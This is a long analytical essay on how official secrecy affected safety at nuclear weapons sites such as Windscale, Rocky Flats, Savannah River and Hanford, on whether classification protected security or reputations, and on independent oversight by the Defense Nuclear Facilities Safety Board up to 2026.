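Some of the warnings came from within Britain. In 1947 Terence Price, a young scientist at Harwell, worked out what would happen if a pile caught fire and its unfiltered air escaped. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the chairman of the design committee told him, "Don't be so silly lad", on the grounds that nobody could filter two tons of air a second. John Cockcroft changed his mind about filters only after a trip to America, where he learned of uranium oxide particles near an air-cooled reactor at Oak Ridge. The particles later turned out to have come from a chemical plant there, so the filters that caught much of the dust in 1957 were installed partly because of a misunderstanding.

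The British lacked experience of running such reactors. In July 1948, American officials discussed their visitors' report that Britain's plutonium seemed intended for weapons. They left the existing exchange alone but decided not to offer any new subjects, according to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948). Many years later, a manager at Pile No. 1 told Digges (2005), a writer for the environmental group Bellona, that the British might have avoided some basic misunderstandings if they had known more about Hanford. He blamed the 1946 law. His claim is plausible, but he didn't say which American knowledge would have prevented the fire. Hanford's reactors were also water-cooled, so not all of their operators' habits would have suited Windscale.

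American secrecy also explains less and less as the 1950s go on. Both piles heated up unexpectedly in 1952, and by October 1957 the British had carried out at least 15 Wigner releases of their own. They could have fixed the following problems without seeing any American documents. Scientists from Harwell attended the first two or three releases and then left the job to the operators. Managers doubled the amount of running they allowed between releases, which gave the energy longer to build up. The assistant manager asked for enough thermocouples to give a complete picture of the core, but got 66 for the graphite and 20 for the fuel, in a reactor with 3,440 fuel channels. David Mosey, who worked on safety in the Canadian nuclear industry, noted that the operators' written guidance was a memo of less than a hundred words.

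The British government's own secrecy mattered after the fire, when Macmillan withheld the Penney Report even from Sir Christopher Hinton. Hinton had directed the building of the piles and now led the electricity industry, which was about to run reactors. Probably no one in Britain had more use for the report. He could still read the published White Papers, and some people took their knowledge to new jobs. Ronald Gausden, who had managed the piles, joined the new nuclear inspectorate in 1960 and later became its head.

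### The two plutonium fires at Rocky Flats

Small pieces of plutonium can catch fire by themselves in air. Workers at Rocky Flats handled the metal through gloves fixed into sealed boxes, parts of which, including plastic windows, could burn. In September 1957, a month before the Windscale fire, plutonium ignited in one of these boxes and the fire spread to the building's air filters.

Neither the public nor the state of Colorado learned of a major plutonium release at Rocky Flats. The federal government had not even confirmed that the plant handled plutonium, according to Albright and O'Neill's *The Lessons of Nuclear Secrecy at Rocky Flats*.

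A worse fire broke out in another plutonium building in May 1969. Firefighters kept it mostly inside, and the state's later health study confirmed that relatively little plutonium escaped. General Edward Giller, who directed the AEC's weapons work, told Congress the next year that without the firefighters the contamination could have covered "hundreds of square miles". If the fire had been a little bigger, he said, "it is questionable whether it could have been contained". Nobody can measure how close the building came to failing, but this assessment came from a senior official of the agency responsible for the plant.

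Albright and O'Neill write that plant officials had ignored the lessons of 1957 "in the climate of secrecy and over-emphasis on production activities". Their essay, which argues for openness, does not try to separate the effect of secrecy from that of the emphasis on production. Lack of information is a poor explanation for the officials' neglect, because Dow ran the plant in both years and its people had fought the first fire. The AEC also had fire-safety standards, but the plant disregarded many of them for much of its history.

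The official in charge of planning for nuclear emergencies told the AEC's investigators that he needed no plans for damage outside the plant, because serious contamination there was impossible. If it were possible, he said, the plant should not be where it was. He was using the plant's location as proof that it was safe. A state health officer who knew about the 1957 release could have quickly refuted this argument, but nobody had told Colorado's government about the release.

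After the 1969 fire, officials again resisted saying that plutonium had escaped. Independent scientists investigated and forced the plant's managers to admit to releases and earlier accidents. The scientists had no access to the plant's secrets, but they knew where to look because the fire was too large to hide.

### The Savannah River incidents

The Savannah River plant in South Carolina is a closer test, because commercial reactors with outside regulators were running at the same time. The chemical company du Pont ran the plant's five reactors for the government from the early 1950s to make plutonium and tritium for weapons.

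In the autumn of 1988, two congressional committees released internal documents about the plant. In one, a 1985 memo, a du Pont supervisor listed the 30 "reactor incidents of greatest significance" since 1957. In 1960, operators restarting a reactor had let its power climb more than 12 times faster than was considered safe. In 1970, two fuel rods had melted. The supervisor blamed many of the incidents on "gross procedural violations", according to Physics Today's *Perils of Aging US Weapons Plants Stir Outrage and Fear*. Another memo described how a foreman tried to stop a leak in 1965 by shutting off a reactor's cooling water, but a senior supervisor prevented him. A du Pont engineer wrote that one trained man had stood between them and disaster.

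Top officials in Washington seem to have known little about this. Glenn Seaborg, a former AEC chairman, did not recall hearing about many of the incidents. Department of Energy officials admitted that they and their predecessors had kept reports of serious accidents from the public.

Du Pont replied that it had told the government's regional offices. Remick (1988), in *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River*, added that the plant had kept a formal system for reporting incidents since 1967 and sent the department daily, monthly and half-yearly reports. He wrote that staff had drawn up the list of 30 because a safety committee wanted them to learn from past mistakes, and that they had shown it to that committee and to the National Academy of Sciences. Remick was the committee's vice chairman, so he was partly defending his own work. But his account fits du Pont's, and it shifts the blame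 from the plant to the regional office, where the reports stopped.

Robert Seamans, who led the agency that owned the plants in the mid-1970s, guessed that local managers passed on so little information because they feared worrying their superiors for nothing, bringing blame on the operators, frightening people nearby or suggesting that the plants could not make enough plutonium and tritium. Managers in any large company could have most of these motives. Physics Today also cited an obsession with secrecy that discouraged people from sharing information even inside the weapons agencies.

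### The P-reactor restart

The documents came out because of trouble at one of the reactors that summer. In April 1988 the department shut the P-reactor to check whether its supports would withstand an earthquake. The job was planned for two weeks but took four months. During the shutdown, some of the tritium in the reactor decayed into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons and so holds back the nuclear reaction. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so about 2% of it would have decayed in that time. The engineer who calculated how the reactor would behave on starting up forgot to allow for the helium-3 and also left out three control rods.

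On 7 August the operators found that the reactor was far less reactive than predicted. The gap was about one and a half times as large as any they had seen. They pointed it out to their supervisor and carried on. The reactor reached 90% of its permitted power, could not hold it, and had to be shut down two days later. The department approved another start the same day based on du Pont's explanation, which nobody had independently checked. Six days later, officials learned that the gap was about twice as large as they had thought.

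Peach (1988), in *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River*, told Congress on behalf of its audit office that the reactor had not been out of control and nobody had been in danger. Reactivity does no harm while it is missing, but operators who do not know where it went cannot know whether it will come back. This amount, added suddenly, would have seriously damaged the reactor before anyone could stop the surge.

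Remick called the episode trivial, but he was writing about the 2% rise in power during the second start, which an operator corrected. He compared it to a car's cruise control drifting from 50 to 51 miles an hour. He was right about the rise, but his article does not mention the unexplained gap that worried Peach.

Operators at a commercial reactor would have had to stop and explain a gap about a third as large between the predicted and actual results. Savannah River's rules did not even require operators to compare the two. The rules for commercial plants were public, so no secrecy law kept du Pont from reading them. In 1981, after the Three Mile Island accident, a department task force recommended that operators learn more reactor physics, and another review repeated the advice in 1986. Du Pont expected to begin a training programme comparable to the commercial ones in 1989.

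Remick conceded that the plant had "not kept up with the outside world in all respects". He attributed this to its unusual design, security restrictions, and complacency after more than 30 years of successful operation. His mention of security restrictions matters because he was otherwise defending the plant.

The restrictions hampered outsiders who might have noticed the gap. A 1986 study of Savannah River, posted by the energy research institute IEER (2012), states that secrecy limited the research and describes most of that secrecy as unjustified. Some of the obstruction did not involve classification. The Christian Science Monitor's *DOE and its own nuclear waste* describes an unclassified report in which an Energy Department engineer criticised how the plant stored some of its waste. His superiors decided not to finalise it, which kept it from becoming routinely available.

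Exposure stopped the reactors quickly, but the habits of the people who ran them changed much more slowly. Once everything was public, the remaining reactors stayed shut for repairs and retraining. In April 1990, Congress's auditors were still telling the department to improve its employees' attitudes (GAO, *Nuclear Safety*, 1990).

### Why secret organisations might learn badly

*The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989) gives the best-known argument that secrecy makes people worse at their work. Kantrowitz, an engineering professor who had chaired a research laboratory, was writing about military technology, but his reasoning also applies to plant safety. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that science advances by trying ideas and eliminating errors. People can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone important, but a "cherished" error is one that powerful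 people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack cherished errors in journals and meetings, while in a secret project the dispute stays inside the organization and the side with more power wins.

The emergency planner at Rocky Flats held a cherished error, if anyone did, because giving it up meant admitting that the plant was in the wrong place. Hanford is harder for Kantrowitz to explain, because its safety staff helped to cut the plant's iodine emissions a thousandfold while the public knew nothing about them. He could answer that this was an ordinary error. But unless we can tell the two kinds of error apart beforehand, any error that a secret organisation corrects can be called ordinary, and no such correction could count against his theory.

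Kantrowitz also argued that the damage from secrecy grows with time. In his view, wartime secrecy worked because people recruited from open institutions in an emergency bring good habits, but those who stay learn to use secrecy to get ahead. The complacency at Savannah River fits this argument, but Hanford's iodine emissions do not, because they were worst at the beginning.

His evidence is thin in any case. His example was codes. The US National Security Agency had objected that a handful of academic mathematicians might publish methods that foreign agencies would otherwise miss. He reasoned that if a few outsiders could find what secret agencies abroad had overlooked, they could do the same for America. But the agency knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking codes, years before academics published it. Long-lived secret organisations can evidently stay good at some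 things.

Safety researchers have a similar disagreement. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that organisations could run dangerous technology with very few accidents if leaders put safety first, provided backups, trained people constantly and let junior staff raise the alarm. None of these conditions requires publicity. The US Navy's reactor programme, which is secretive and famously strict, says it has never had a reactor accident, though outsiders can't easily check.

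The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this optimistic view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of how the American military handled nuclear weapons. The commands he studied had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, but he still found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence, and a faulty alarm at a base in Wisconsin sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them before take-off.

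Sagan thought secrecy was only one of several reasons such organisations learned poorly. It keeps one unit from hearing about another's mistakes. But the causes of a near miss are also often unclear, the people who would have to report it may get the blame, and leaders tend to take a narrow escape as proof that the safeguards work. His opponents can reply that no American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. The two sides disagree over whether the narrow escapes were due to luck or skill.

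### Production, self-regulation, immunity and ignorance

Production pressure is probably the strongest rival to secrecy as an explanation for why the plants were unsafe. On this view, managers knew the risks, accepted them for the sake of the bomb, and would have done so even under press scrutiny. By 1964 the Savannah River reactors were running at more than five times their design power because the AEC wanted more material. John Herrington, the energy secretary in 1988, admitted that his department had often overlooked safety to keep weapons production on schedule. At Windscale, operators loaded tritium cartridges into the core because Britain was hurrying to build a hydrogen bomb. At Rocky Flats, Rockwell's bonuses rewarded output.

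But power companies also lose money every day a reactor stands idle. In 1988, du Pont went on where a power company would have had to stop under rules enforced by an outside body. So production pressure seems most dangerous where operators regulate themselves and nobody outside can resist it.

Peach blamed self-regulation for the P-reactor affair, and his evidence supports him. Even the chairman of the department's new safety advisory committee first heard about the restart from a newspaper reporter, a week after the department knew. An inspector with a clearance and the power to shut down the reactor could have enforced the commercial rule without publishing anything. If Peach is right, the direct cause was the lack of an independent inspector. Secrecy contributed indirectly because, as Hazel O'Leary later told the Senate, it was one reason the plants had no such inspector.

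The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 cannot explain why weapons reactors fell behind civilian reactors in safety, because it covered both. The Act limited what nuclear companies could owe after an accident, and the government stood behind its weapons contractors, so companies had less reason to prevent accidents. The rule that the EPA could not fine or sue another federal agency explains more, at least at Rocky Flats.

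Much of the harm at Hanford occurred because scientists did not know in 1949 that iodine reached children through milk. Secrecy may have helped keep them ignorant by limiting how many people could look at the problem. A vet or dairy scientist who saw the readings from farm animals might have asked about the milk.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

Even without secrecy, a lesson may not reach the people who need it. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a commercial nuclear power station in Ohio, and let cooling water escape. Because of a misleading gauge, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency supply. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at low power and was not damaged.

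Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, saw what could have happened. In February 1978 one of them, Bert Dunn, urged the company to tell its customers not to shut off emergency cooling too early. Colleagues raised questions and passed the memos around, but the company sent no warning. On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators there also cut back the emergency water. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

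No secrecy law prevented anyone from warning other plants. The federal regulator knew about the incident at Davis-Besse but did not alert them to the danger. Dunn's memos were private company papers, not a published warning that people ignored, but the company was free to send them to anyone.

Within seven months of the accident, a presidential commission had traced the memos and published its findings. The power companies then set up a body to share reports of each other's mishaps. After the 1957 plutonium fire at Rocky Flats, by contrast, nobody outside the weapons programme could hold such an inquiry, and the plant went on much as before until it had another fire.

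### Cause, delay or concealment

| Hazard | What secrecy did | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Windscale fire | Perhaps contributed to the cause; hid the detailed findings | Weak for cause, strong for concealment |
| Hanford's routine releases | Hid them and took away people's chance to avoid exposure | Strong |
| Green Run | Probably made the release possible | Moderate, and mostly inference |
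| Rocky Flats fire of 1969 | Prolonged a fire risk that the staff already knew about | Moderate |
| Rocky Flats waste | Prolonged some illegal practices; mattered little for others | Strong for the hidden drums, weak for the spraying |
| Savannah River reactors | Helped outdated practices to last | Moderate |

Nobody has shown that secrecy caused the Windscale fire, because nobody has identified anything the Americans knew that would have changed what the operators did in October 1957.

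The Green Run is the only case in which secrecy may have created the hazard. The Air Force could hardly have expected the towns downwind to agree if it had announced that Hanford would switch off its scrubbers for a night. It might have gone ahead anyway, as the government did with many bomb tests, so this remains a judgement about what people would have tolerated.

Staff at Rocky Flats and Savannah River knew about the fires and reactor incidents, but nobody outside the programme knew enough to ask why nothing had changed. Production pressure and self-regulation did at least as much as secrecy to keep the bad practices going, though secrecy made both harder to challenge.

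## Which nuclear secrets protected security and which protected reputations

Officials who withheld information about the weapons plants usually said they were protecting national security. One way to test this claim is to ask what a rival government would have gained from the information's release, and whether officials could have warned the public without revealing the parts useful to a rival.

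### What a rival could have learned

The Green Run is the strongest case for secrecy, because its purpose was a real intelligence secret. Ordinary safety information could also have helped the Soviet Union hide its plants. In 1948 the AEC prepared a public pamphlet, *Handling Radioactive Wastes in the Atomic Energy Program*. ACHRE found that the Defense Department objected to the part about Hanford because any account of how the plant reduced contamination might show the Soviet Union how to avoid detection. The Air Force's survey flights of March 1949 supported this objection by showing that the measures that protected Hanford's neighbours had also hidden the plant from the air.

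The AEC approved the pamphlet anyway on 7 October 1949, less than three weeks before the meeting that planned the Green Run. The text gave no specific numbers, and the commissioners hoped it would "dispel and allay possible latent hysteria". In this case, worry about public opinion led officials to publish something the military wanted to keep secret.

Officials treated figures as more sensitive than descriptions. In 1954, during a major expansion of Hanford, they discussed whether to publish data on contamination in the Columbia River. Herbert Parker, the safety chief, warned that they might have to close parts of the river to public fishing. Some officials worried that outsiders could calculate Hanford's plutonium output from the data. Parker and others also warned that news of the contamination could hurt public relations. For both reasons, Hanford published no figures and gave no public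 warning about the fish until many years later.

Security was a good reason to withhold figures on how radioactive the fish were, but a poor reason not to warn anglers. Officials could have closed a stretch of river without publishing the figures. A Soviet analyst would have learned only that contamination had passed some limit, which is a crude guide to plutonium output.

The main cases look like this when the hazard, the purpose and the means are considered separately:

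| Case | Hazard | Purpose | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale fire | Officials could warn about iodine safely, and did; polonium was a clue to bomb-making | Good reason to hide the tritium work, which was part of the hydrogen bomb programme | Good reason to hide the design of the cartridges, but not the lack of a manual |
| Green Run | A short notice was possible, but people would have asked about other nights | Good reason: the Soviet Union could have hidden its plants | Good reason: the details showed which precautions hid a plant |
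| Hanford's routine releases | Officials could have given advice without figures | Little left to hide, since the public knew that Hanford made plutonium | Some reason: exact figures might have revealed output |
| Rocky Flats waste | Little reason: the FBI examined the waste without exposing weapons secrets | Little left to hide by the 1980s | Good reason to hide how workers made bomb parts, but not how they stored sludge |

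The polonium and the river figures are the hardest to judge, because describing the hazard would also have given away part of the secret.

### Dugway and the prospectors

From 1949 to 1952 the Army's Chemical Corps scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum over the Dugway Proving Ground, in the Utah desert, to test prototypes of radiological weapons. These weapons were meant to spread radioactive material to injure people or make land temporarily uninhabitable. The 65 tests were small compared with a working weapon, which would have needed millions of curies per square mile. But the tantalum had a half-life of 117 days, and in 1952 trucks were still stirring up radioactive dust.

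The idea of such weapons was already public. In 1948 the AEC's medical advisers complained that nearly every Sunday supplement carried a distorted version of it, and they urged the agency to declassify the broad subject. The panel planning the research agreed that the programme's existence should not be classified.

Officials kept the field tests secret anyway. In 1949 Defense Secretary Louis Johnson briefed President Truman using a memorandum that called the risk "negligible". It also said there could be "an adverse public reaction" if the tests became known too early, because people did not truly understand radiation.

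That August a safety panel met under Joseph Hamilton, a Berkeley scientist who strongly supported the programme. Albert Olpin, the president of the University of Utah, pointed out that uranium prospectors were searching the state with Geiger counters and might come across the site. Hamilton thought the danger to health relatively slight, but he feared what public attention would do to the programme. He wrote that it was "imperative" to keep prospectors from surveying the contaminated ground, seemingly more because they might detect the contamination than because it might harm them.

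Hamilton then proposed announcing the tests. ACHRE suggests he may have reasoned that the programme would attract less attention if officials announced it and played it down than if somebody discovered it. The Chemical Corps drafted a press release, but AEC and Defense Department officials rejected it as "not desirable". The Corps tried again, citing the prospectors, and the chairman of the Defense Department's liaison committee with the AEC refused.

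The Chemical Corps, which was developing the weapon, wanted to announce the tests, but its superiors refused. If an announcement had threatened to reveal anything important, the Corps should have been the first to object. ACHRE found no document explaining how even a general announcement would harm security. But it also found no record of the decisions, so officials may have had other reasons.

The programme stayed formally secret until 1974, and few people had heard of it before GAO reported on it in 1993. Even then, GAO could document only six of the Dugway tests.

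### The Conant committee

In February 1949 James Forrestal, Johnson's predecessor, had asked James Conant, the president of Harvard, to chair a confidential committee. Its job was to advise on what the public should know about atomic, biological, chemical and radiological weapons and how to defend against them. The committee deadlocked that October, and officials went on as before.

The majority opposed saying more about the power of atomic weapons, partly because the public had not asked. Some pressure groups had asked, but the majority suggested ignoring them because they did not represent general opinion. According to ACHRE, the majority also feared that any official statement, however well argued, could badly upset people and give pressure groups something to twist.

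James Hershberg, Conant's biographer, noticed that the members' list of reasons did not mention any military benefit to the Soviet Union. The omission is odd because Forrestal had asked them what was safe to release, though they may have thought the point too obvious to write down.

### The 1947 memorandum

Medical experiments provide the clearest evidence that officials used classification to avoid embarrassment. In the 1940s, doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected about 18 people with plutonium to learn how the body distributes and excretes it. In December 1946, a senior medical officer on the project recommended declassifying a report on two of them. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that an Atomic Energy Commission declassification officer objected because the report did not show that the patients had consented and because the government might face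 "a devastating lawsuit".

In a memorandum of 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission told declassification staff to release no document that mentioned human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify such papers as secret. Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) printed his words when the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments released the memorandum.

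That July, the heads of biology and health at Argonne, an AEC laboratory, said declassifying the reports would not harm the national interest. The AEC still refused, because the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment. A fuller report on the injections became the basis for widely used plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not obtain it until 1971.

Haywood's memorandum was about experiments on people, so it does not prove that the AEC hid accidents for the same reason. But in September 1947 Albert Holland, the agency's acting medical adviser, proposed to go further and make all documents that gave information about "known medical or public health hazards" confidential. He would have left medical papers unclassified only if, among other things, they would not cause "mass hysteria" or claims against the AEC and its contractors.

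Until at least April 1949, public relations and insurance staff reviewed medical research reports before the AEC declassified them, according to ACHRE. The insurance branch noted that one paper on radiation "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees. The AEC said publicly secrecy should be limited to national security.

### Why outsiders could not tell the motives apart

The official who classifies a document also judges whether the reason for classifying it is good enough, and outsiders can see neither the document nor the reason. With restricted data, nobody had to give a reason. Some AEC and Defense Department staff also told researchers that information was not classified but that they should keep it from the press, which left no classification decision to challenge.

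An official could also have both motives at once. ACHRE thought that some officials who wrote about "public opinion" may have sincerely believed that bad publicity endangered national security. Macmillan could have defended withholding the Penney Report to protect his agreement with the Americans in much the same way.

Officials who were unsure whether to classify something had good reason to do so. The National Academies reviewed the Department of Energy's classification system and found that its incentives favoured classifying too much. An official who releases a real secret may do permanent damage, while the harm from keeping a needless secret falls mostly on other people.

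Disagreement inside a programme is a useful clue to the real motive for secrecy. At Argonne and in the Chemical Corps, people who knew the secrets saw no harm in disclosure, but officials more concerned with lawsuits or public opinion overruled them. By contrast, the military's objection to the waste pamphlet concerned a specific Soviet countermeasure. Outsiders usually learn of such disagreements only after the files are opened.

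### Whether public alarm is a security matter

Officials had a serious argument that their secrecy protected national security and not just their reputations. If frightened residents had forced Hanford to close in 1949, the United States would have lost its supply of new plutonium just as the Soviet Union was starting to build bombs. That would have damaged American defence more than most leaks would have.

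ACHRE accepted that public reaction could be a legitimate reason for secrecy when a programme was vital to the nation's security. But the nation also had a vital interest in letting the public take part in government, so ACHRE held that such secrecy had to meet a high standard of need. Elsewhere it warned that officials could use the public-reaction argument to hide "precisely those matters that most affect us all".

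Another problem with the officials' reply is that it justifies the most secrecy where people most need a warning, because the more dangerous a programme is to its neighbours, the more likely they are to object.

The Dugway tests do not seem to meet ACHRE's standard. By 1953 only the Chemical Corps still had a strong interest in radiological weapons, and the military cancelled the next round of tests when budgets shrank. Plutonium production at Hanford was vital, but to meet the standard officials would still have had to show that a warning about fish might stop it. Britain's experience suggests that they overestimated the risk. The whole country learned from the 1957 milk ban that its main plutonium works had contaminated nearby farms, and the weapons programme carried on.

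Secrecy also created distrust that later became a problem for the weapons programme itself. In *Responsible Openness* (1997), the Openness Advisory Panel, a group of outside advisers, warned the Department of Energy that it would soon have to choose sites for making tritium and move radioactive materials through many towns. The panel thought this would be harder if people suspected the department of hiding risks and past accidents.

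### What happened when the secrets came out

On 7 December 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced the department's largest release of secrets up to then. *Openness* (O'Leary, 1993) said that 204 of the country's 925 nuclear tests had been unannounced and that the government had made about 89 tonnes of plutonium for weapons. Officials had kept those tests secret so that the Soviet Union would not know when to monitor them. *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1993) reported that 36 of the secret tests had accidentally released radioactive particles into the air, apparently without lasting damage.

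O'Leary held back a fifth of the department's classified research on one type of fusion because it might help someone build a weapon. She also did not yet disclose the size of the arsenal or yearly plutonium output, although she said the yearly figures would help people near the plants understand their exposure. Weeks reports in *Will O'Leary Legacy Last?* that the department reviewed more than 11 million pages from 1994 to 1996 but still had about 280 million classified pages.

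Critics said Hazel O'Leary was giving away vital secrets. Within days the columnist Frank Gaffney compared her announcement to Pearl Harbor, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a group that favoured openness. In 1996 Caspar Weinberger, a former defense secretary, accused her of "unilateral and wholesale declassifying". Schwartz (1996) replied in *Hazel O'Leary does us a favor by declassifying data* that she had released information selectively and with the Defense Department's approval.

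The most specific accusation was wrong. In June 1999 Representative Curt Weldon told the House he had heard that O'Leary herself had given a magazine the design of the W87 nuclear warhead. A letter in the Federation of American Scientists' *Letters to the Editor* (1999) pointed out that the magazine had credited the diagram to an environmental group, and the group confirmed this. The diagram also left out crucial features and contained at least one error.

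Real weapons secrets did get out by mistake when other departments sent old AEC papers to the National Archives without realising what was in them. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2000) counts more than 1,000 documents, totalling 14,890 pages, and reports that officials said only one had reached a reader without a clearance. O'Leary had not selected these papers for release, but the mistake supports her critics' case for caution, because secrets can go unnoticed in ordinary files.

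By the mid-1990s the Department of Energy treated all health and safety information as unclassified in principle, but much of it was in documents that also contained weapons secrets, so someone had to check them page by page. The National Academies estimated that checking all the department's classified papers would take almost 9,000 person-years. It recommended that authors keep the secret parts of new documents separate, which is much easier than removing them decades later.

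Albright and O'Neill write that the Department of Energy released its records of the 1957 and 1969 fires at Rocky Flats without harming national security. Albright served on the Openness Advisory Panel, so he was not neutral, but critics of the department's openness complained about the release of weapons data, not fire reports.

Even if these releases did no harm in the 1990s, some of the information could have done harm earlier. The National Academies thought plutonium totals could have helped Soviet war planners but mattered much less after the Cold War. Old bomb designs, however, had become more sensitive, because a simple design is more useful to a new nuclear state or a terrorist group than to a superpower. News of the 1957 fire would have confirmed that Rocky Flats handled plutonium and given the Soviet Union some propaganda, but it is hard to see what else the Soviets would have gained.

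After allegations of Chinese spying at the weapons laboratories, Congress and the administration tightened controls again and froze automatic declassification, according to the Belfer Center's *Energy's secrets finding balance*. But a regulation that the Energy Department had issued in December 1997 survived. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification prohibitions* (2014) forbids officials to classify nuclear information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment, or delay the release of information "bearing solely on the physical environment or public or ...". The current code also forbids them to keep information classified for these reasons.

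Haywood's instruction would plainly have broken this rule. The word "solely" would probably have kept the Columbia River figures outside the health and safety clause, because the figures could also have revealed how much plutonium Hanford was making.

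## Independent safety checks inside secret programmes

A rule against classifying information to hide embarrassment does little if the officials who would be embarrassed also apply it. The usual answer is an independent inspector who is cleared to see secret material but may not publish it freely. In principle, the inspector can check a plant's safety on behalf of its neighbours without revealing anything to a foreign government, and cleared evaluators could test secret AI models in the same way.

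How well an independent safety check works inside a secret programme depends on who controls the overseer's access and what happens to the findings. An inspector who needs the owner's permission to enter is no better off than the inspectors at Rocky Flats. Even an inspector with full access can only complain unless someone is required to respond. If the response is also secret, the public has to trust that the oversight is working.

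### Reviewing secret releases in advance

The Army's radiological weapons tests at Dugway had an early form of independent safety check. Joseph Hamilton's panel of outside experts considered dangers to civilians, water, crops and animals, while the Chemical Corps remained responsible for its own workers. Before the panel first met, Hamilton objected to using tantalum because it would stay radioactive for so long. He suggested gold-198, which has a half-life of 2.7 days, so only about a thousandth would have remained after four weeks. The Corps used tantalum anyway. The panel let the tests continue, partly because radiation surveys showed that the contamination had not spread far.

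ACHRE concluded that the panel had handled serious health questions responsibly, but that a supporter of the programme should not have chaired it. The committee proposed in 1995 that an independent panel review any release into the environment that the government planned to make in secret. It thought citizens could reasonably ask whether a release was necessary given the alternatives, and whether officials had minimised the risk and provided for any harm. They could also ask officials to disclose the release as early as possible and keep records good enough to trace its effects on health.

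Researchers could reconstruct Hanford's Green Run from its records, but not the 1944 release, whose detailed records no longer exist. A review panel might also have asked why the Air Force needed to turn off the scrubbers as well as use barely cooled fuel, though its experts would have known no more than Hanford's did about the risk from contaminated milk.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

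The main American attempt at permanent oversight by people with security clearances is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). Congress created it in September 1988, a few weeks after the failed restart of the P-reactor at Savannah River. The president appoints its five members, who must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

In 2020 the Board oversaw more than 150 facilities at ten sites, according to GAO. It had about 90 staff in 2019, most of them technical. Ten resident inspectors worked at five of the sites and sent weekly reports to headquarters. The Board may investigate any practice that could endanger the public, examine the design of new plants and review the DOE's safety standards. The law requires the energy secretary to give it "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary.

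But the Board can't fine anyone, set rules, shut down a plant or force the DOE to fix a problem. It can recommend a change, which the energy secretary must then accept or reject in writing, publishing the reasons and sending them to Congress. It can also legally require the DOE to report on a safety problem by a fixed date.

In 2019 the Board recommended safety improvements at the Savannah River tritium plants because it was concerned that a severe accident, such as a fire started by an earthquake, could give people working nearby large doses of tritium. The DOE rejected the recommendation. The Board can also require reports, and in October 2023 it ordered the DOE to report yearly on its progress in upgrading safety systems and finishing its analysis. This suggests that the DOE was doing some of the work it had formally refused to promise. The DOE did not submit the report due on 4 April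 2026.

The DOE can also take years to carry out a recommendation it has accepted. DNFSB's *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020) concerns the department's nuclear safety requirements. Six years after the Board published it for public comment in March 2020, the DOE still had not delivered everything it had planned in response.

### The 2018 order and how Congress answered it

In May 2018 the DOE replaced its manual on dealing with the Board with a more restrictive document, Order 140.1. The deputy secretary said the old manual had blurred the line between the department, which owned and regulated the plants, and the Board, an outside adviser. The law does give the Board only an advisory role, but the order also limited what the Board could see.

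That September, the Board's chairman protested that the order wrongly reduced the Board's ability to do its job. The secretary replied that it did not hinder the Board at all. The following April, Board member Joyce Connery said at a public meeting that staff at one site had been shut out of certain meetings "two times in a row", according to *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order* (Leone, 2019).

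Congress sided with the Board in December 2019, amending the law so that the energy secretary could refuse access only to people who lacked the right clearance or did not need the information for their duties. It also confirmed that the Board could see the DOE's internal deliberations, provided it did not publish them. The DOE issued a new order in June 2020. GAO found that the old order had contained restrictions that even the earlier law did not support. It advised the DOE and the Board to put their understanding in writing, which they did in 2022.

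The Board won largely because it could object openly. It held two public hearings on the order in 2018, and its letters were public. An overseer that could report only to the department would have had to request access from the same people who were refusing it.

### The Board in 2026

By 2026 the Board had only one member. Connery, by then its chair, retired in January 2025, leaving two members when the Board needs three for a quorum. Thomas Summers finished his term that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that the Board would lose the power to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum, in January 2026. That deadline passed without new members. Before he left, Summers gave senior staff the authority to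 demand reports from the DOE, so the Board kept some of its power.

The Board had not had all five members since before the pandemic (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025), but its loss of access is recent. In July 2025 the Board told Congress that the DOE had not refused any of its requests in the past six months (DNFSB, 2025). A year later it reported eight explicit refusals in six months and many unanswered requests, and called its access problems the most significant in its history (DNFSB, 2026).

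Most of the refusals came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the DOE that makes nuclear weapons. They included these:

| What the Board asked for | Why it wanted it | NNSA's reason for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| A seat on a regular safety call | Sites use the call to share problems and lessons | The call was only for NNSA and its contractors |
| Weekly reports from Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee | To follow operations there | They contained deliberations |
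| Technical reviews behind two exemptions at Pantex, in Texas | To judge whether the exemptions from nuclear safety rules were sound | The reviews were for internal use |
| The schedule of certain weapons experiments in Nevada | To plan its oversight of hazardous work | The schedule went beyond the Board's mission |

The DOE already trusted the Board's staff with secrets, and none of its reasons for objecting to their oversight was that they lacked clearances or might leak a weapons secret.

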